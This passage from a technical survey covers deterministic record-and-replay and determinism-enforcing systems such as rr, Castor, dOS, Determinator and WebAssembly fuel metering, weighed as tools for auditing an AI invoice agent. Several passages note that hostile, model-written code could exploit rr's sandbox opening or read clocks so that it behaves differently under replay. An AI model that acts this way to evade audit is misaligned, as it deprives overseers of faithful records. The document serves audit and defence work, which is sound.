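O'Callahan and colleagues measured rr on a laptop with a four-core Intel processor, 16 GB of memory and a solid-state disk. They ran each of five workloads six times, discarded the first result and averaged the rest. In the table, 1× is the normal running time. The "one core" column shows the effect of confining the program to a single core without recording it.

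| Workload | Recording | Replay | One core | Compressed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 732 MB of source files | 1.49× | 0.72× | 0.98× | 19.03 MB/s |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49× | 1.01× | 1.07× | 0.79 MB/s |
| Network test of the file server Samba | 1.57× | 1.23× | 0.95× | 6.85 MB/s |
| Octane, a JavaScript benchmark | 1.79× | 1.56× | 1.36× | 0.08 MB/s |
| Building a program with eight parallel jobs | 7.85× | 11.93× | 3.36× | 15.82 MB/s |

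Recording added 49% to 79% to the running time of four of the workloads. Replaying the file copy took less time than the original run because the system calls did less work. The website now reports slowdowns as low as 1.2× on Firefox test suites.

The parallel build went from 21 seconds to about 165. Much of the slowdown came from running on a single core, which alone made the build 3.36 times slower. Recording multiplied the time by another 2.3, mainly because the build started 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived. No other workload started more than 89.

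rr slows short processes heavily because its method of speeding up system calls takes time to start working. With ptrace alone, each call requires four switches between the program and rr. To avoid these switches, rr loads into the program a small library that carries out common calls and saves their results directly. This reduced the slowdown on the Firefox tests from 4.66× to 1.49×. But a new process makes at least 80 system calls before the library is ready, so a process that exits soon afterwards hardly benefits.

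The invoice agent would probably slow down much less than the parallel build, because it spends most of its time waiting for the model, the databases and the bank, and one worker can run while the other waits. A coding agent that repeatedly compiles software and runs large test suites could slow down as much as the build.

The log rates in the table don't include copies of program files or large blocks of input data. On a file system that supports cloning, rr can keep these as clones, which take up no extra space until someone changes or deletes the original. The file copy produced 586 MB of cloned blocks per second, and the build 5.5 MB. Even excluding cloned data, continuous recording at the rate of the Firefox tests would produce about 68 GB a day. An agent that mostly waits would produce less, since the log grows with the program's activity.

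### What rr cannot record

Graphics processors (GPUs) can write to a program's memory at times that rr can't observe, so rr blocks programs from accessing GPUs directly. This rules out the usual way of running a language model locally. A hosted model is easier to support because its text arrives over the network.

Memory that the program shares with an unrecorded process causes the same difficulty. On Linux desktops, programs commonly share memory with the sound server and the display server, so rr turns off this sharing and makes them communicate through sockets, whose messages it can record. In other cases, the user can often solve the problem by recording both processes.

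rr's most serious limitation for safety is that it was designed for programs that are not malicious. The library that saves system-call results runs inside the program's own memory, and O'Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't protect it from a hostile program. To record programs that run in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, rr leaves a small opening through which a program written to exploit it could escape. Many agents execute code that the model has just written, so a trustworthy harness is not enough. ReVirt is better suited to hostile code because it records from underneath the operating system.

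rr can be hard to use on cloud servers because it needs the processor's performance counters, which providers often hide from customers. Some counters can reveal what other customers on the same machine are doing. O'Callahan (2017) argues that the branch counter doesn't pose this risk, because a count that other customers could influence would be useless for replay. In 2017, most cloud providers offered no counters.

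A modified version of rr, rr.soft's *Software Counters mode rr*, adds instructions to the program that count its progress, so it works in containers and on cloud machines without access to the hardware counters. The extra instructions slow the program down, and the public version supports only 64-bit x86 processors.

### Which processors rr supports now

The 2017 report said that rr could not work on ARM processors, which are common in phones and increasingly in servers. To update a shared value safely, ARM programs at the time used a pair of instructions. One read the value, and the other stored a new one only if nothing had disturbed the memory in between. A hardware interrupt could make the store fail, and the program would then retry, adding branches that a replay might not repeat. O'Callahan (2018), in *RISC-V and deterministic record/replay tools (i.e. rr)*, warned designers of the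 newer RISC-V processors about the same problem and suggested that rr could probably cope if the processor reported each failed store.

Later ARM processors can make the update with a single compare-and-swap instruction, which removes the retries caused by interrupts. By May 2021, rr had experimental support for 64-bit ARM programs that use this instruction (O'Callahan, writing as roc, 2021, *Instant replay*). The README for rr 5.9.0 lists certain 64-bit ARM designs, including the Neoverse N1 for servers and Apple's M-series, as well as Intel processors from the 2010 Nehalem generation onwards and certain AMD processors from the Zen generation onwards. All of them must run Linux.

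rr gained support for AMD processors in September 2020. According to its wiki, recording on Zen processors is unreliable unless the user turns off a hardware optimisation called SpecLockMap, using a script that must be rerun after every restart. Developers also have to add new processor models individually. They added AMD's Strix Halo in October 2025 and Intel's Core Ultra 7 255U in February 2026, according to rr's commit log.

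An auditor may replay a recording on a different make of processor from the operator's. Recordings from AMD machines generally replay on Intel ones if the replayer reports the AMD chip's identity and features to the program and works around a difference in older floating-point hardware. But O'Callahan (2021), in *rr Trace Portability*, found that RSQRTSS, an instruction that computes an approximate reciprocal square root, gives different results on AMD and Intel processors. A program that uses it could diverge on the auditor's machine even if the recording is accurate.

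### Recording a whole machine or a library

A recorder can also log the inputs to an entire virtual machine, as ReVirt did. The machine emulator QEMU can do this too. It logs keyboard and mouse input, network packets, sound and serial-port input, and clock readings. It doesn't log reads from the virtual disk, because replaying from the same initial disk produces the same data. QEMU can also measure progress more easily, by counting the instructions it simulates instead of relying on a hardware counter.

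A whole-machine record includes the operating system and every program on it, so nobody has to describe hundreds of system calls. But the investigator needs a copy of the whole machine, and recording becomes very slow when the machine has several cores. In *KRR*, Zhang, Gong and Fonseca (2025) built a whole-machine recorder that lets only one virtual core run at a time. They compared it with KRR, which records only the kernel and lets the applications run in parallel. The table shows how much each recorder slowed a build of the Linux kernel, relative to an unrecorded build on the same number of cores.

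| Cores | Whole machine | Kernel only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11× | 1.15× |
| 2 | 3.26× | 1.22× |
| 4 | 6.27× | 1.26× |
| 8 | 11.47× | 1.56× |
| 32 | 37.20× | 8.68× |

On one core, recording the whole machine added slightly less overhead than recording only the kernel. But when the whole machine was recorded on eight cores, the build took more than seven times as long as with kernel-only recording, and longer than it had on one core. Recording only the kernel helped because applications, which do most of a build's work, could then run in parallel.

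KRR can't replace rr in an agent audit because it skips the applications during replay, and an agent's harness is an application. A narrower recording boundary can also produce a larger log. On ordinary database workloads, KRR logged 53 MB per second, while recording the whole machine produced 8 MB per second, because KRR had to save everything the applications passed to the kernel.

R2 records at a higher level, where the program calls library functions. Guo and colleagues reported its large saving in log size for a program that repeatedly queried a 3 MB SQLite database. Recording at the Windows interface produced 890 MB of log and more than doubled the running time, while recording at the SQLite interface produced 3 MB and added 9.6% to the running time. The difference was so large because SQLite wrote and reread temporary files, and recording at the Windows interface captured all that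 traffic.

To get these savings, the developer has to describe every function on the boundary, including which memory it changes and which calls depend on each other. Guo and colleagues needed two person-days to describe SQLite's 153 functions. They covered the first 500 or so functions of the Windows interface in a week, with the help of descriptions that Microsoft had already written. A mistake in a description can leave an input out of the log. To catch such mistakes, R2 checks during replay that the program calls the same functions in the same order.

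R2 can make threads take turns, or it can let them run in parallel and record only the order of calls that depend on each other. On the Apache web server, with 50 clients downloading 64 KB files, R2 reduced throughput by 9% when threads took turns and by 3.6% when they ran in parallel. In parallel mode, however, R2 can't guarantee a correct replay if the program has data races.

### Why racing threads are costly to record

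When two threads race on different cores, any read from shared memory may return a value the other thread has just written, which makes the read a nondeterministic input. A program can make billions of memory accesses per second, and ordinary processors don't record their order across cores. Recorders that add instructions to check every read can capture the races, but they slow the program greatly.

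SMP-ReVirt, a successor to ReVirt, reduces the number of events it records by tracking whole pages of memory, typically 4 KB each. Several cores may read a page at once, but a core must become its only owner before writing to it. The recorder logs each change of ownership, which is enough to reproduce the order of conflicting accesses. These changes are slow, however, because the processor has to stop the program and notify other cores. Ownership can also move back and forth between cores when their threads use unrelated data on the same page. *A Couple Of Papers About Commodity Multicore Record And Replay* (O'Callahan, 2017) notes that three of SMP-ReVirt's six benchmarks ran more slowly when recorded on four cores than they would have if recorded on one.

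DoublePlay runs a second copy of the program to find an order of execution that will replay correctly on a single core. Its average overhead was only 15% with two threads and 28% with four, but it needed twice the processor time. O'Callahan calculates that the second copy adds at least 100% overhead if the program can already use every core. DoublePlay must also hold back all output until it has checked the stretch of execution that produced it. An agent could tolerate a short delay before sending a payment, but a program that needs an immediate reply from another system might not work.

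An approach with less overhead is to record only the places where the program explicitly coordinates its threads, such as when one takes a lock. *Towards Practical Default-On Multi-Core Record/Replay* (Mashtizadeh, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017) describes a system called Castor that does this. Castor's modified compiler finds these operations in the source code and adds instructions to log them. Each log entry includes a reading from a hardware clock that all the cores share, so threads can keep separate logs and Castor can put the entries in order afterwards. Logging an event takes only about 80 to 200 processor cycles.

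Recording with Castor reduced throughput by about 1% for the database PostgreSQL, 3% for the web server Lighttpd and 7.5% for the data cache memcached. Another web server, Nginx, lost about 1% until it reached ten cores and 160,000 requests per second, when the loss rose to 9% because one core could no longer keep up with the log. A company ran Castor on a live memcached service written in Go, where recording increased processor time by 5% and produced 220 MB of uncompressed log an hour.

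Castor also logs a hash of the data a program writes out, so a replay that produced a different account number would fail even if the program took the same path. An auditor can add checks or correct the code, recompile the program and replay it, as long as the changes don't alter the sequence of logged events.

Castor doesn't record data races, so it can guarantee an exact replay only up to the first one. Mashtizadeh and colleagues consider this a minor problem. Languages such as C11 and Go treat data races as bugs, and of 65,861 bugs that developers fixed in the Chromium browser over four years, only 165 were data races. A testing tool found 131 of these, and none reached a release. These figures can't include races that nobody noticed, and Chromium's developers test for races more thoroughly than most. Zhang and colleagues reject the method for operating-system kernels, where data races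 are common.

Most agents' threads spend their time waiting for replies, so running one thread at a time is probably the better choice for them. It gives an exact replay even if the code has races. For programs that need all their cores, O'Callahan and colleagues thought the best hope was a processor that records memory conflicts itself. Another option is to change how threads share memory so that a race has the same outcome every time and the recorder doesn't need to log it.

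## Schedulers and operating systems that enforce determinism

A deterministic scheduler makes a program's threads interact in the same order on every run that has the same inputs. It bases that order on how far each thread has progressed, never on real time. A recorder therefore doesn't need to log the order, because the scheduler reproduces it during replay.

A deterministic scheduler can greatly shrink the log needed for replay. *Deterministic Process Groups in dOS* (Bergan, Hunt and colleagues, 2010) describes dOS, a version of Linux with such a scheduler. When the benchmark fmm ran on four threads, dOS's log grew by 1.1 MB a day, compared with 83.6 GB a day for SMP-ReVirt, which logs the order of conflicting memory accesses. The comparison favours dOS somewhat, because SMP-ReVirt also logs what happens inside the operating system, but SMP-ReVirt's log was at least a thousand times larger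 for every program compared.

### How a deterministic scheduler works

Devietti, Lucia and colleagues showed in *DMP* (2009) how easily timing changes a result. They had two threads wait for each other and then write different values to the same variable. In 1,000 runs on a dual-core processor, the first thread won the race 83.2% of the time. When each thread cleared a 2 MB block of memory beforehand, which changed only the timing, that share fell to 33.9%.

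The simplest way to make thread scheduling deterministic is to run one thread at a time, in a fixed order, and switch after a fixed amount of work, called a quantum, such as 10,000 instructions. Because this rule fixes the switching points, they don't have to be logged as they do in rr. But extra cores still don't help, and in Devietti and colleagues' simulations the slowdown grew almost in proportion to the number of threads.

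Most of this waiting is unnecessary. Devietti and colleagues point out that a program behaves the same way if each read gets its value from the same write as before. Threads that aren't exchanging data can therefore run in parallel, in any order, without affecting the result.

CoreDet, a compiler and runtime for C and C++ programs, takes advantage of this. Bergan, Anderson and colleagues, in *CoreDet* (2010), divide the run into rounds. In one version of their method, each round has three stages:

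1. **Parallel:** All threads run at once, each for up to one quantum. A thread's writes go into a private buffer that the other threads can't see. When it reads, it checks its own buffer first and then the shared memory, which nobody changes during this stage. A thread that needs a lock stops and waits for the serial stage.
2. **Commit:** The buffered writes go into shared memory as if the threads had delivered them one after another in a fixed order. If two threads wrote to the same place, the write from the later thread in that order remains.
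3. **Serial:** The threads that were waiting for locks take turns, again in the fixed order.

Suppose the quantum is 10,000 instructions and the invoice agent's two workers already have their replies from the databases. Worker A runs 9,900 instructions before it tries to lock the shared list to add its finding, and Worker B runs 9,500. With ordinary threads, either could get the lock first, depending on which core is faster at that moment. Under CoreDet, both reach the lock in the first round and wait. A then goes first on every run with the same inputs, because it comes first in the fixed order.

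CoreDet measures a quantum with counting code that the compiler inserts into the program. dOS uses the processor's instruction counter instead. Like rr, it stops the thread slightly early, then steps through the remaining instructions, up to about 200, one at a time.

dOS also has a different way of keeping threads apart. It assigns each page of memory either to one thread or to all of them as read-only. A thread that wants to write to a read-only page, or to touch another thread's page, has to wait for the serial stage. CoreDet offers a similar method as an alternative to buffering. It adds less work to each memory access, but the threads spend more time waiting for one another.

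### Outside events are still inputs

The example above assumed that both database replies had already arrived. In the original invoice run, B finished before A, possibly because the supplier register replied sooner. No scheduler can control when an outside database replies.

Bergan and colleagues distinguish between internal nondeterminism, which comes from the threads themselves, and external nondeterminism, which comes from the outside world. dOS removes the internal kind within a chosen group of processes and leaves the external kind to a helper program called a shim. For each read from outside, the shim can log the data and how long the thread waited for it. The wait is measured in logical time, which advances whenever the group moves from one stage of a round to the next. During replay, the shim delivers the same reply at the same logical time, so B's finding again ends up ahead of A's.

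The recording boundary determines what counts as external. When Bergan and colleagues ran the compression program pbzip2 on a disk image and treated the file system as internal, the log grew by 5.7 MB a day. When they treated the file system as external, the recorder had to save the whole disk image, and the log grew by 295.7 GB a day.

### What each system makes deterministic

*Kendo* (Olszewski, Ansel and Amarasinghe, 2009) fixes only the order in which threads acquire locks, not every exchange between them. It gives each thread a logical clock, derived from the processor's performance counters, that advances as the thread works. A thread may take a lock only when its clock is behind every other thread's. If two clocks are equal, the thread with the lower number goes first.

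Kendo doesn't have to track ordinary memory accesses, so it slowed a set of benchmarks by only 16% on average on four processors. But it guarantees a repeatable result only if the program has no data races. Olszewski and colleagues call this guarantee weak determinism, and reserve "strong determinism" for a fixed order of all accesses to shared data. They doubted that anyone could provide strong determinism efficiently without special hardware.

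*Grace* (2009) presents a system for fork-join programs, in which a parent starts several threads and waits for them to finish. The system turns the threads into separate processes, each with its own memory, and commits their changes in the order a sequential program would have made them.

| System | What it makes repeatable | Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMP | All communication through shared memory | Mainly new processor hardware | 21% or 38% on average with 16 simulated threads, depending on the design |
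| CoreDet | All communication through shared memory | Compiler and runtime | Each thread runs about 1.2 to 6 times slower |
| Kendo | Order of lock acquisitions | Runtime library | 16% on average with 4 processors |
| Grace | Results of fork-join programs | Processes with sequential commits | Programs may need modest changes |
| dOS | Shared memory, pipes and signals within a group of processes | Modified Linux kernel | Parallel programs run about 1.2 to 10 times slower |

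The slowdown under dOS varies widely because it depends on how often threads share data. With eight threads, a financial benchmark with little sharing took 1.3 times as long as usual. The benchmark fmm, whose threads share data constantly, took 10.1 times as long and spent about 90% of its time in the serial stage.

Programs that spend much of their time waiting slowed down less. The Chromium browser loaded the *New York Times* home page in 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8. The Apache web server delivered 100 KB pages at the normal rate because the network was the bottleneck either way. With 10 KB pages, which require many more system calls, its throughput fell from about 10,000 requests per second to between 3,600 and 7,400.

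### Two assignments that race

A deterministic scheduler makes the outcome of a data race repeatable but does not remove the race. Aviram, Weng and colleagues, in *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* (2010), illustrate this with two variables, x starting at 1 and y at 2, and two threads, one executing `x = y` and the other `y = x`.

If x starts at 1 and y at 2, and two ordinary threads run `x = y` and `y = x` at the same time, the result depends on timing. If `x = y` finishes before the other starts, both variables end up as 2. If `y = x` finishes before the other starts, both end up as 1. If both threads read before either writes, the variables swap values.

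Suppose one thread runs `x = y` while another runs `y = x`, and `y` starts at 2. CoreDet's scheduler always produces the same result for the same input, but that result depends on where the quanta end. If both assignments run in the parallel stage of one round, each thread reads the old value and the variables swap. If a quantum ends just before `y = x`, that assignment runs a round later and both variables become 2. A programmer can't tell which will happen from these two lines alone, and a change elsewhere in the program could alter the result.

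Aviram and colleagues propose giving each thread a private copy of the shared data to read and write, then merging the changes at points that the program specifies. If one thread sets x to y while another sets y to x, each reads the old value of the other's variable, so the two values swap every time.

| Method | Final values of x and y | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threads | 2 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 1 | Timing |
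| Deterministic scheduler | Any of these, but always the same for the same input | Where the quanta end |
| Private copies | 2 and 1 | The program's own merge points |

### Determinator

Aviram and colleagues built an experimental operating system, Determinator, around private copies. It runs programs in what they call spaces. A space has a single thread and its own private memory. Spaces form a tree, and each can communicate only with its parent and its children. The kernel offers just three system calls:

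- `Put` copies data into a child space and can start the child running.
- `Get` copies data out of a child space.
- `Ret` stops the calling space and returns control to its parent.

If a parent space calls `Put` or `Get` while its child is still running, the kernel makes the parent wait until the child stops. The two spaces therefore always synchronize at the same points in their programs, however fast each one runs.

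To run the two racing assignments, the parent uses `Put` to give each child a copy of x and y, and has the kernel save a snapshot of that copy. One child changes x to 2, and the other changes y to 1. The parent then calls `Get` on each child with the Merge option, and the kernel copies back only the bytes that differ from the snapshot. The parent ends up with x equal to 2 and y equal to 1.

If a byte has changed in both the parent and the child since the snapshot, the kernel reports an error, much as it would for a division by zero. If two children write to the same byte, this error occurs when the parent collects the second child. CoreDet would keep one of the two values and report nothing.

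The invoice agent would run into this error. Both workers start with a copy of the same empty list and write their finding into the first free position, so the harness would stop when it collected the second worker's changes. To fix this, the programmer could give each worker its own position and have the harness collect A's finding first, then B's. The prompt would then always list the findings in that order, even if the supplier register answered first. As long as each worker only waits for its reply, the order in which they finish would no longer be an input to record.

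#### Removing other sources of timing

Programs can also learn about timing from clocks, so Determinator gives ordinary spaces no access to clocks, processor cycle counters or writable shared memory. Only the root space, at the top of the tree, can use devices directly, though it can delegate this privilege. When a program asks for the time, the request goes up the tree, and a supervising space can log the answer, replay an old one or make one up.

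Even names can reveal timing. On Unix, the kernel gives each new process a number that depends on what other programs have recently started. In Determinator, the program chooses the numbers for its child processes and the addresses of its memory.

Some common ways of coordinating threads are incompatible with this design. A lock goes to whichever thread requests it first, so Determinator doesn't support locks directly. Nor can a program check which of its children finished first. Aviram and colleagues give the example of `make`, a tool that builds software, when the user limits it to two tasks at a time. If the second task finishes early, `make` immediately starts a third on Unix, but on Determinator it has to wait for the first task, even if a processor is idle. Aviram and colleagues suggest removing the limit and leaving the scheduling to the kernel, which can use timing without exposing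 it to the program.

An agent that sends the same question to two search services and uses the first answer it gets would have the same problem. It would have to wait for a particular service, or receive the order of arrival as an explicit input from a more privileged space.

Each process also works on its own copy of the file system, and its parent merges the changes when the process ends. Processes can add lines to the same log without conflict, but if two processes have otherwise changed the same file, the system discards one version and marks the file, and any later attempt to open it fails. This is reasonable for a build that someone can fix and repeat, but Aviram and colleagues acknowledge that interactive use would require a method that doesn't lose data.

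### Why the kernel should enforce determinism

CoreDet's counters, buffers and scheduler are in the same memory as the program they control. A program with a memory bug could overwrite them, so CoreDet guarantees determinism only for programs without such bugs. Bergan and colleagues expect accidental errors to cause nondeterminism only rarely, but hostile code could cause it deliberately by changing the counters or reading a clock directly.

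This matters for agents that run code the model has just written, because such code could use the clock to behave differently during a replay.

Determinator's kernel enforces determinism from outside the program's memory. Aviram and colleagues say that, barring faults in the kernel or processor, unprivileged programs "cannot behave nondeterministically even by deliberate design". The code that emulates Unix files and threads runs without privileges, so a bug there can produce wrong results, but those results will be repeatable. In an earlier draft, they call deterministic execution "a security principle" because malware in an unprivileged program should be unable to evade replay-based analysis.

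The draft also sketches two arguments that Determinator's three system calls cannot introduce nondeterminism. One relies on the known result that Kahn networks are always deterministic. These networks consist of sequential processes that communicate only through one-to-one channels and wait when they try to read from an empty one. Determinator's calls can be rewritten as messages over such channels.

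The other argument is by induction. Suppose everything before a certain meeting of two spaces had only one possible result. The program determines which spaces meet and at what point, and the effect of the meeting depends only on their contents beforehand, so the meeting also has only one possible result. Repeating this step covers the whole run. Both arguments are only sketches of a proof, and they don't rule out mistakes in the kernel's code.

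A conventional kernel is harder to make deterministic. dOS runs existing Linux programs without changes, but Linux has more than 250 system calls and often exposes the same information in several places. A program can learn process numbers from system calls, from special files and sometimes from its own memory. Bergan and colleagues list several gaps in their guarantee. For example, dOS doesn't control memory that processes outside the group can change, and a request for memory can succeed on one run and fail on another if the machine is short of memory.

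Hostile code running under an operating system that enforces determinism could still ask a remote server for the time. But the answer would arrive as an external input, so a supervising program could record it and supply the same answer during replay.

### How fast Determinator ran

Aviram and colleagues compared Determinator with Ubuntu Linux on a machine with 12 AMD cores. Programs whose threads worked for long periods without interacting generally ran about as fast on both. These programs included a password search, a multiplication of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a sorting program and a Fourier transform. But the password search was 2.25 times faster on Determinator with all 12 cores. Aviram and colleagues suspected a bottleneck in how Linux handles threads but didn't find the exact reason.

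Two matrix-factoring programs whose threads interact often ran much more slowly on Determinator than on Linux. Every interaction on Determinator requires system calls and changes to the memory mapping, so the overhead rises with the number of interactions. Sorting and matrix multiplication were also slow on small problems, because the threads had little work to do between interactions.

Determinator can run programs written for ordinary threads by adding a deterministic scheduler on top of its spaces. Aviram and colleagues tested this with an option-pricing program. They used a quantum of 10 million instructions, or a few milliseconds of work, and enforced it with a kernel feature that stops a space after a set number of instructions. The program needed no changes but ran with an overhead of about 35%.

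A longer quantum would reduce that overhead, because the scheduler would stop the threads less often. But threads can exchange data only when a quantum ends, so a thread that needs a lock from another might have to wait longer.

The invoice agent's workers interact only when they report their findings, so enforcing determinism would probably add little processor time. However, the prototype could not have run the agent, because it had no permanent storage and did not support ordinary internet connections. Programs that communicate a lot could also have been slow, because all input and output passed through the tree of spaces.

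Aviram and Ford (2012), in *A Generalized Reduction Construct for Deterministic OpenMP*, acknowledged that Determinator's few ways of coordinating threads made it inflexible. They argued that programmers often use locks only because they lack a better tool for a task whose result shouldn't depend on timing, such as adding up the results from several threads. They proposed a general operation that combines results in a fixed order. With eight threads, it would combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on:

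$$((z_0 \circ z_1) \circ (z_2 \circ z_3)) \circ ((z_4 \circ z_5) \circ (z_6 \circ z_7))$$

The operations within each level of this tree can run in parallel, but their grouping never changes. This also keeps the rounding the same when the operations sum decimal numbers.

*DDOS* (Hunt, Bergan and colleagues, 2013) later extended deterministic scheduling beyond one machine by combining it with control over the network that connects the machines. But these systems were research prototypes, and the CoreDet code is no longer supported, according to uwsampa's *CoreDet* page on GitHub.

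### Why determinism may not make a program reliable

A program that passes a test under a deterministic scheduler will pass again with exactly the same input, but the result is little evidence that it will pass with similar inputs. In the earlier example, Worker A reached the lock after 9,900 instructions, just before its quantum of 10,000 ended. If the next purchase order has one more line and A needs 10,100 instructions, its quantum ends before it reaches the lock. B then adds its finding in the first round and A in the second, so the prompt lists them in the opposite order and the model may answer differently.

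Researchers at Columbia University who had built deterministic schedulers argued that determinism is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliability. It isn't sufficient because a deterministic system may use a different schedule, or order of thread interactions, for every input. Changing one bit of a file could replace a schedule that works with one that triggers a bug. The bug could also disappear when a developer adds a line of code to investigate it, or when a user removes a credit card number from the bug report.

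Determinism isn't necessary because a program that can follow only two schedules is easy to test, even if timing determines which one it follows. The researchers think that the real difficulty is the number of possible schedules. If $m$ threads each take the same lock $k$ times, the number of possible orders is

$$\frac{(mk)!}{(k!)^m}$$

Two threads that each take a lock ten times can do so in 184,756 different orders. A deterministic scheduler fixes one order for each input, but the program may still use many different orders across all inputs.

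This objection matters little when replaying a finished run, because the replay uses exactly the recorded inputs. It is more serious when an auditor changes one input to find out what caused a payment. If the corrected account number takes a few more instructions to check, the threads may interact in a different order. The payment could then change because the findings are in a new order, even if the model would have ignored the account number itself. The auditor needs to compare the thread order in the two runs, or use a program whose results don't depend on it.

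### Using the same schedule for many inputs

The Columbia researchers' answer is stable multithreading, which uses one schedule for a range of inputs. It often works because much of a program's input has no effect on how its threads coordinate. The compression program PBZip2, for instance, divides a file into blocks, and the file's contents don't affect which thread gets which block. In a typical setup, PBZip2 needs only two schedules for each number of threads, one for files that divide evenly and one for all others.

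TERN stores schedules from earlier runs. For each one, it computes the conditions an input must meet for the schedule to fit. It starts with every branch in the program that depended on the input, then discards those that affected only the work inside a single thread. For a simple version of PBZip2 running two threads, the only remaining condition is that the number of threads is two. When a new input meets the conditions of a stored schedule, TERN makes the threads follow that schedule. Otherwise, it runs the program normally and records a new schedule.

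TERN controls only locks and similar operations, so data races can still cause variation. A second system, PEREGRINE, also fixes the order of the memory accesses involved in races. The added overhead is acceptable because races are rare. In seven programs known to contain them, the researchers found at most ten races per run, among millions of memory accesses.

The researchers tested PEREGRINE on 18 programs. For nine of these, its conditions for reusing a schedule matched or nearly matched the best ones they could work out by hand. In three of four test workloads, a small number of stored schedules covered more than 90% of the inputs. In the fourth, a database workload with more random requests, stored schedules covered 44.2%. Most programs slowed down by less than 15%. Two programs with very frequent locking slowed down more, but by less than 50%.

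Fewer schedules also make programs easier to check. A tool that looked for data races only under the schedules PEREGRINE would enforce found seven harmful races that earlier tools had missed, and it raised no false alarms in 10 of the 18 programs.

The invoice agent would suit this approach, because an extra line in a purchase order doesn't change how many workers there are or how often they take the lock. Once the system had stored a schedule in which A reports first, it could reuse that schedule for every invoice, and B would wait if necessary.

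Other programs are less suitable. One program in the study searches files for a keyword and takes a lock each time it finds a match, so a schedule that fits one set of files is unlikely to fit another. The programmer can tell the system to ignore that lock, but has to know that this is safe. Servers are also difficult because requests arrive at unpredictable times. PEREGRINE collects requests into batches and runs each batch under a stored schedule, so some requests have to wait. TERN and PEREGRINE need to analyse a program's source code, and their developers described both as research prototypes not ready for general use.

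## Metering work instead of time

Suppose a supplier sends the invoice agent a 40,000-line file, and the harness gives its invoice parser one second to read it. On the operator's busy server, the parser runs out of time, so the harness passes the invoice to a person. Months later, an auditor replays the run on an idle machine. The parser finishes in 0.8 seconds, so the harness builds a payment order that isn't in the record. The replay diverges even though nobody altered the log and the recorder saved every file and reply.

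A time limit makes the program's behavior depend on the speed of the machine. The harness could log that the limit had expired, but the parser may already have saved some of the invoice lines, so a replay would have to stop it at the same instruction. rr can do this, with some difficulty, by counting branches in hardware. It is simpler for the harness to give the parser a budget of counted work, called fuel, and stop it when the fuel runs out. Deterministic schedulers end a thread's quantum in much the same way. Blockchains call the budget gas.

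Take a loop that costs 7 units per pass and a budget of 10,000 units. If the meter refuses to start a pass that the program can't pay for, the loop always completes 1,428 passes:

$$10{,}000 = 1{,}428 \times 7 + 4$$

The program stops with 4 units left, on any machine and under any load. If the budget were replaced with a limit of one millisecond, a processor that executes a billion of these operations per second would complete 142,857 passes, and one half as fast would complete 71,428. Even on a single machine, the number would change when other programs compete for the processor.

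### How a runtime counts fuel

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that compilers can produce from languages such as C, Rust and Go. A program called a runtime translates it into the processor's own instructions and can insert code that counts fuel. Fuel metering therefore doesn't need the hardware counters that cloud providers often hide. The inserted code counts WebAssembly operations, not machine instructions, so the total can be the same on Intel and ARM processors.

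The source code of Wasmtime, an open-source runtime, assigns one unit of fuel to most operations and none to those that only mark the program's structure, such as the start of a loop. Entering a function also uses one unit, so even an empty function uses some fuel. One of Wasmtime's tests runs a loop of five operations ten times. The loop uses 50 units, the two operations that set it up use 2, and entering the function uses 1, for a total of 53.

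Updating the counter after every operation would be slow, so the compiler adds up the work in each stretch of code that has no branches or calls, and inserts one instruction that adds the total to the counter. The counter starts at a negative number, such as −10,000, and rises towards zero. The program checks the counter whenever it enters a function and at the start of each pass through a loop. The function checks are needed because a program can do a lot of work without loops. If one function calls a second ten times, the second calls a third ten times, and so on for nine levels, the program makes a billion calls.

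Wasmtime charges for a stretch of code at the end of that stretch, so a program can slightly exceed its budget. In the example above, the program would begin pass 1,429 with 4 units left and stop 3 units over the limit. It would still stop at the same point every time, as replay requires.

When the fuel runs out, the host (the program that started the WebAssembly code) can either end the code for good by raising a trap or pause it by making it yield, according to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*. If the code is paused, the host can decide whether to resume it later.

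### Fuel compared with epochs

Wasmtime also offers a clock-based method with less overhead. The host increments a shared counter at regular intervals, called epochs, for example every millisecond. The compiled code compares the counter with a deadline at function entries and loop starts. Hostile code can't skip this check, so epochs are a safe way to limit how long untrusted code computes. But the same program with the same inputs may stop at different points in different runs, or finish in some and not in others.

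| | Fuel | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | WebAssembly operations | Clock intervals |
| Same stopping point on every run | Yes, if the program is otherwise deterministic | No |
| What it limits | Work | Computing time |
| Reported slowdown | 24–34% | About 10%, or 14.4% in a 2026 test |
| Growth in compiled code for a JavaScript engine | 26% | 15% |

The slowdowns come from different programs, so they give only a rough comparison. Developer Sergei Pepyakin (pepyakin) measured the fuel slowdown in small benchmarks in 2022. *Add epoch-based interruption* (cfallin, 2022), the proposal that introduced epochs, gives the code-size figures and reports that epochs were about twice as fast as fuel on some workloads, especially programs with many branches. Wasmtime's *Struct Config* mentions differences of up to two or three times in some measurements.

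Much of the overhead of fuel comes from updating the counter. When pepyakin removed the checks but kept the counter, the overhead was still 10–25%. A Wasmtime maintainer explained that the program must repeatedly load the counter from memory and store it back, while an epoch check only reads a value that rarely changes. Keeping the counter permanently in one processor register, and checking it only from outside at intervals, reduced the overhead to about 5%.

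That design stops the program late and at an unpredictable point. It can still give repeatable results if the host discards all the work of a program that exceeds its budget, as a database rolls back a failed transaction. *Can async traps subsume epoch-interruptions?* (Pepyakin, 2022) therefore describes the method as deterministic only if the user accepts some concessions. The method would suit the invoice parser, whose partial results the harness can discard, but not a program that has already sent a payment.

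Epoch checks may also become faster. In spring 2026, erikrose proposed replacing the comparison with a read from a page of memory that the host makes inaccessible when time is up. On a JavaScript engine, these reads added 2.8% overhead, compared with 14.4% for the existing checks. The test didn't include the time needed to handle the interruption itself, and the new method would still stop programs at unpredictable points.

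### What else can vary in WebAssembly

Fuel guarantees a repeatable stopping point only if the program takes the same steps each time. WebAssembly is mostly deterministic, but Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* lists several exceptions:

- **Host functions.** A WebAssembly program can reach files, clocks and networks only through functions that the host supplies. The host can withhold the nondeterministic ones or replace them with controlled versions. For an agent, these functions are a natural recording boundary.
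- **NaN values.** A calculation such as zero divided by zero gives NaN, meaning "not a number". Many bit patterns represent NaN, and different machines may produce different ones. A program that stores the result and reads it back as an integer can tell them apart, and may then take a different branch. Wasmtime can replace every NaN with one standard pattern, at the cost of extra checks after floating-point operations.
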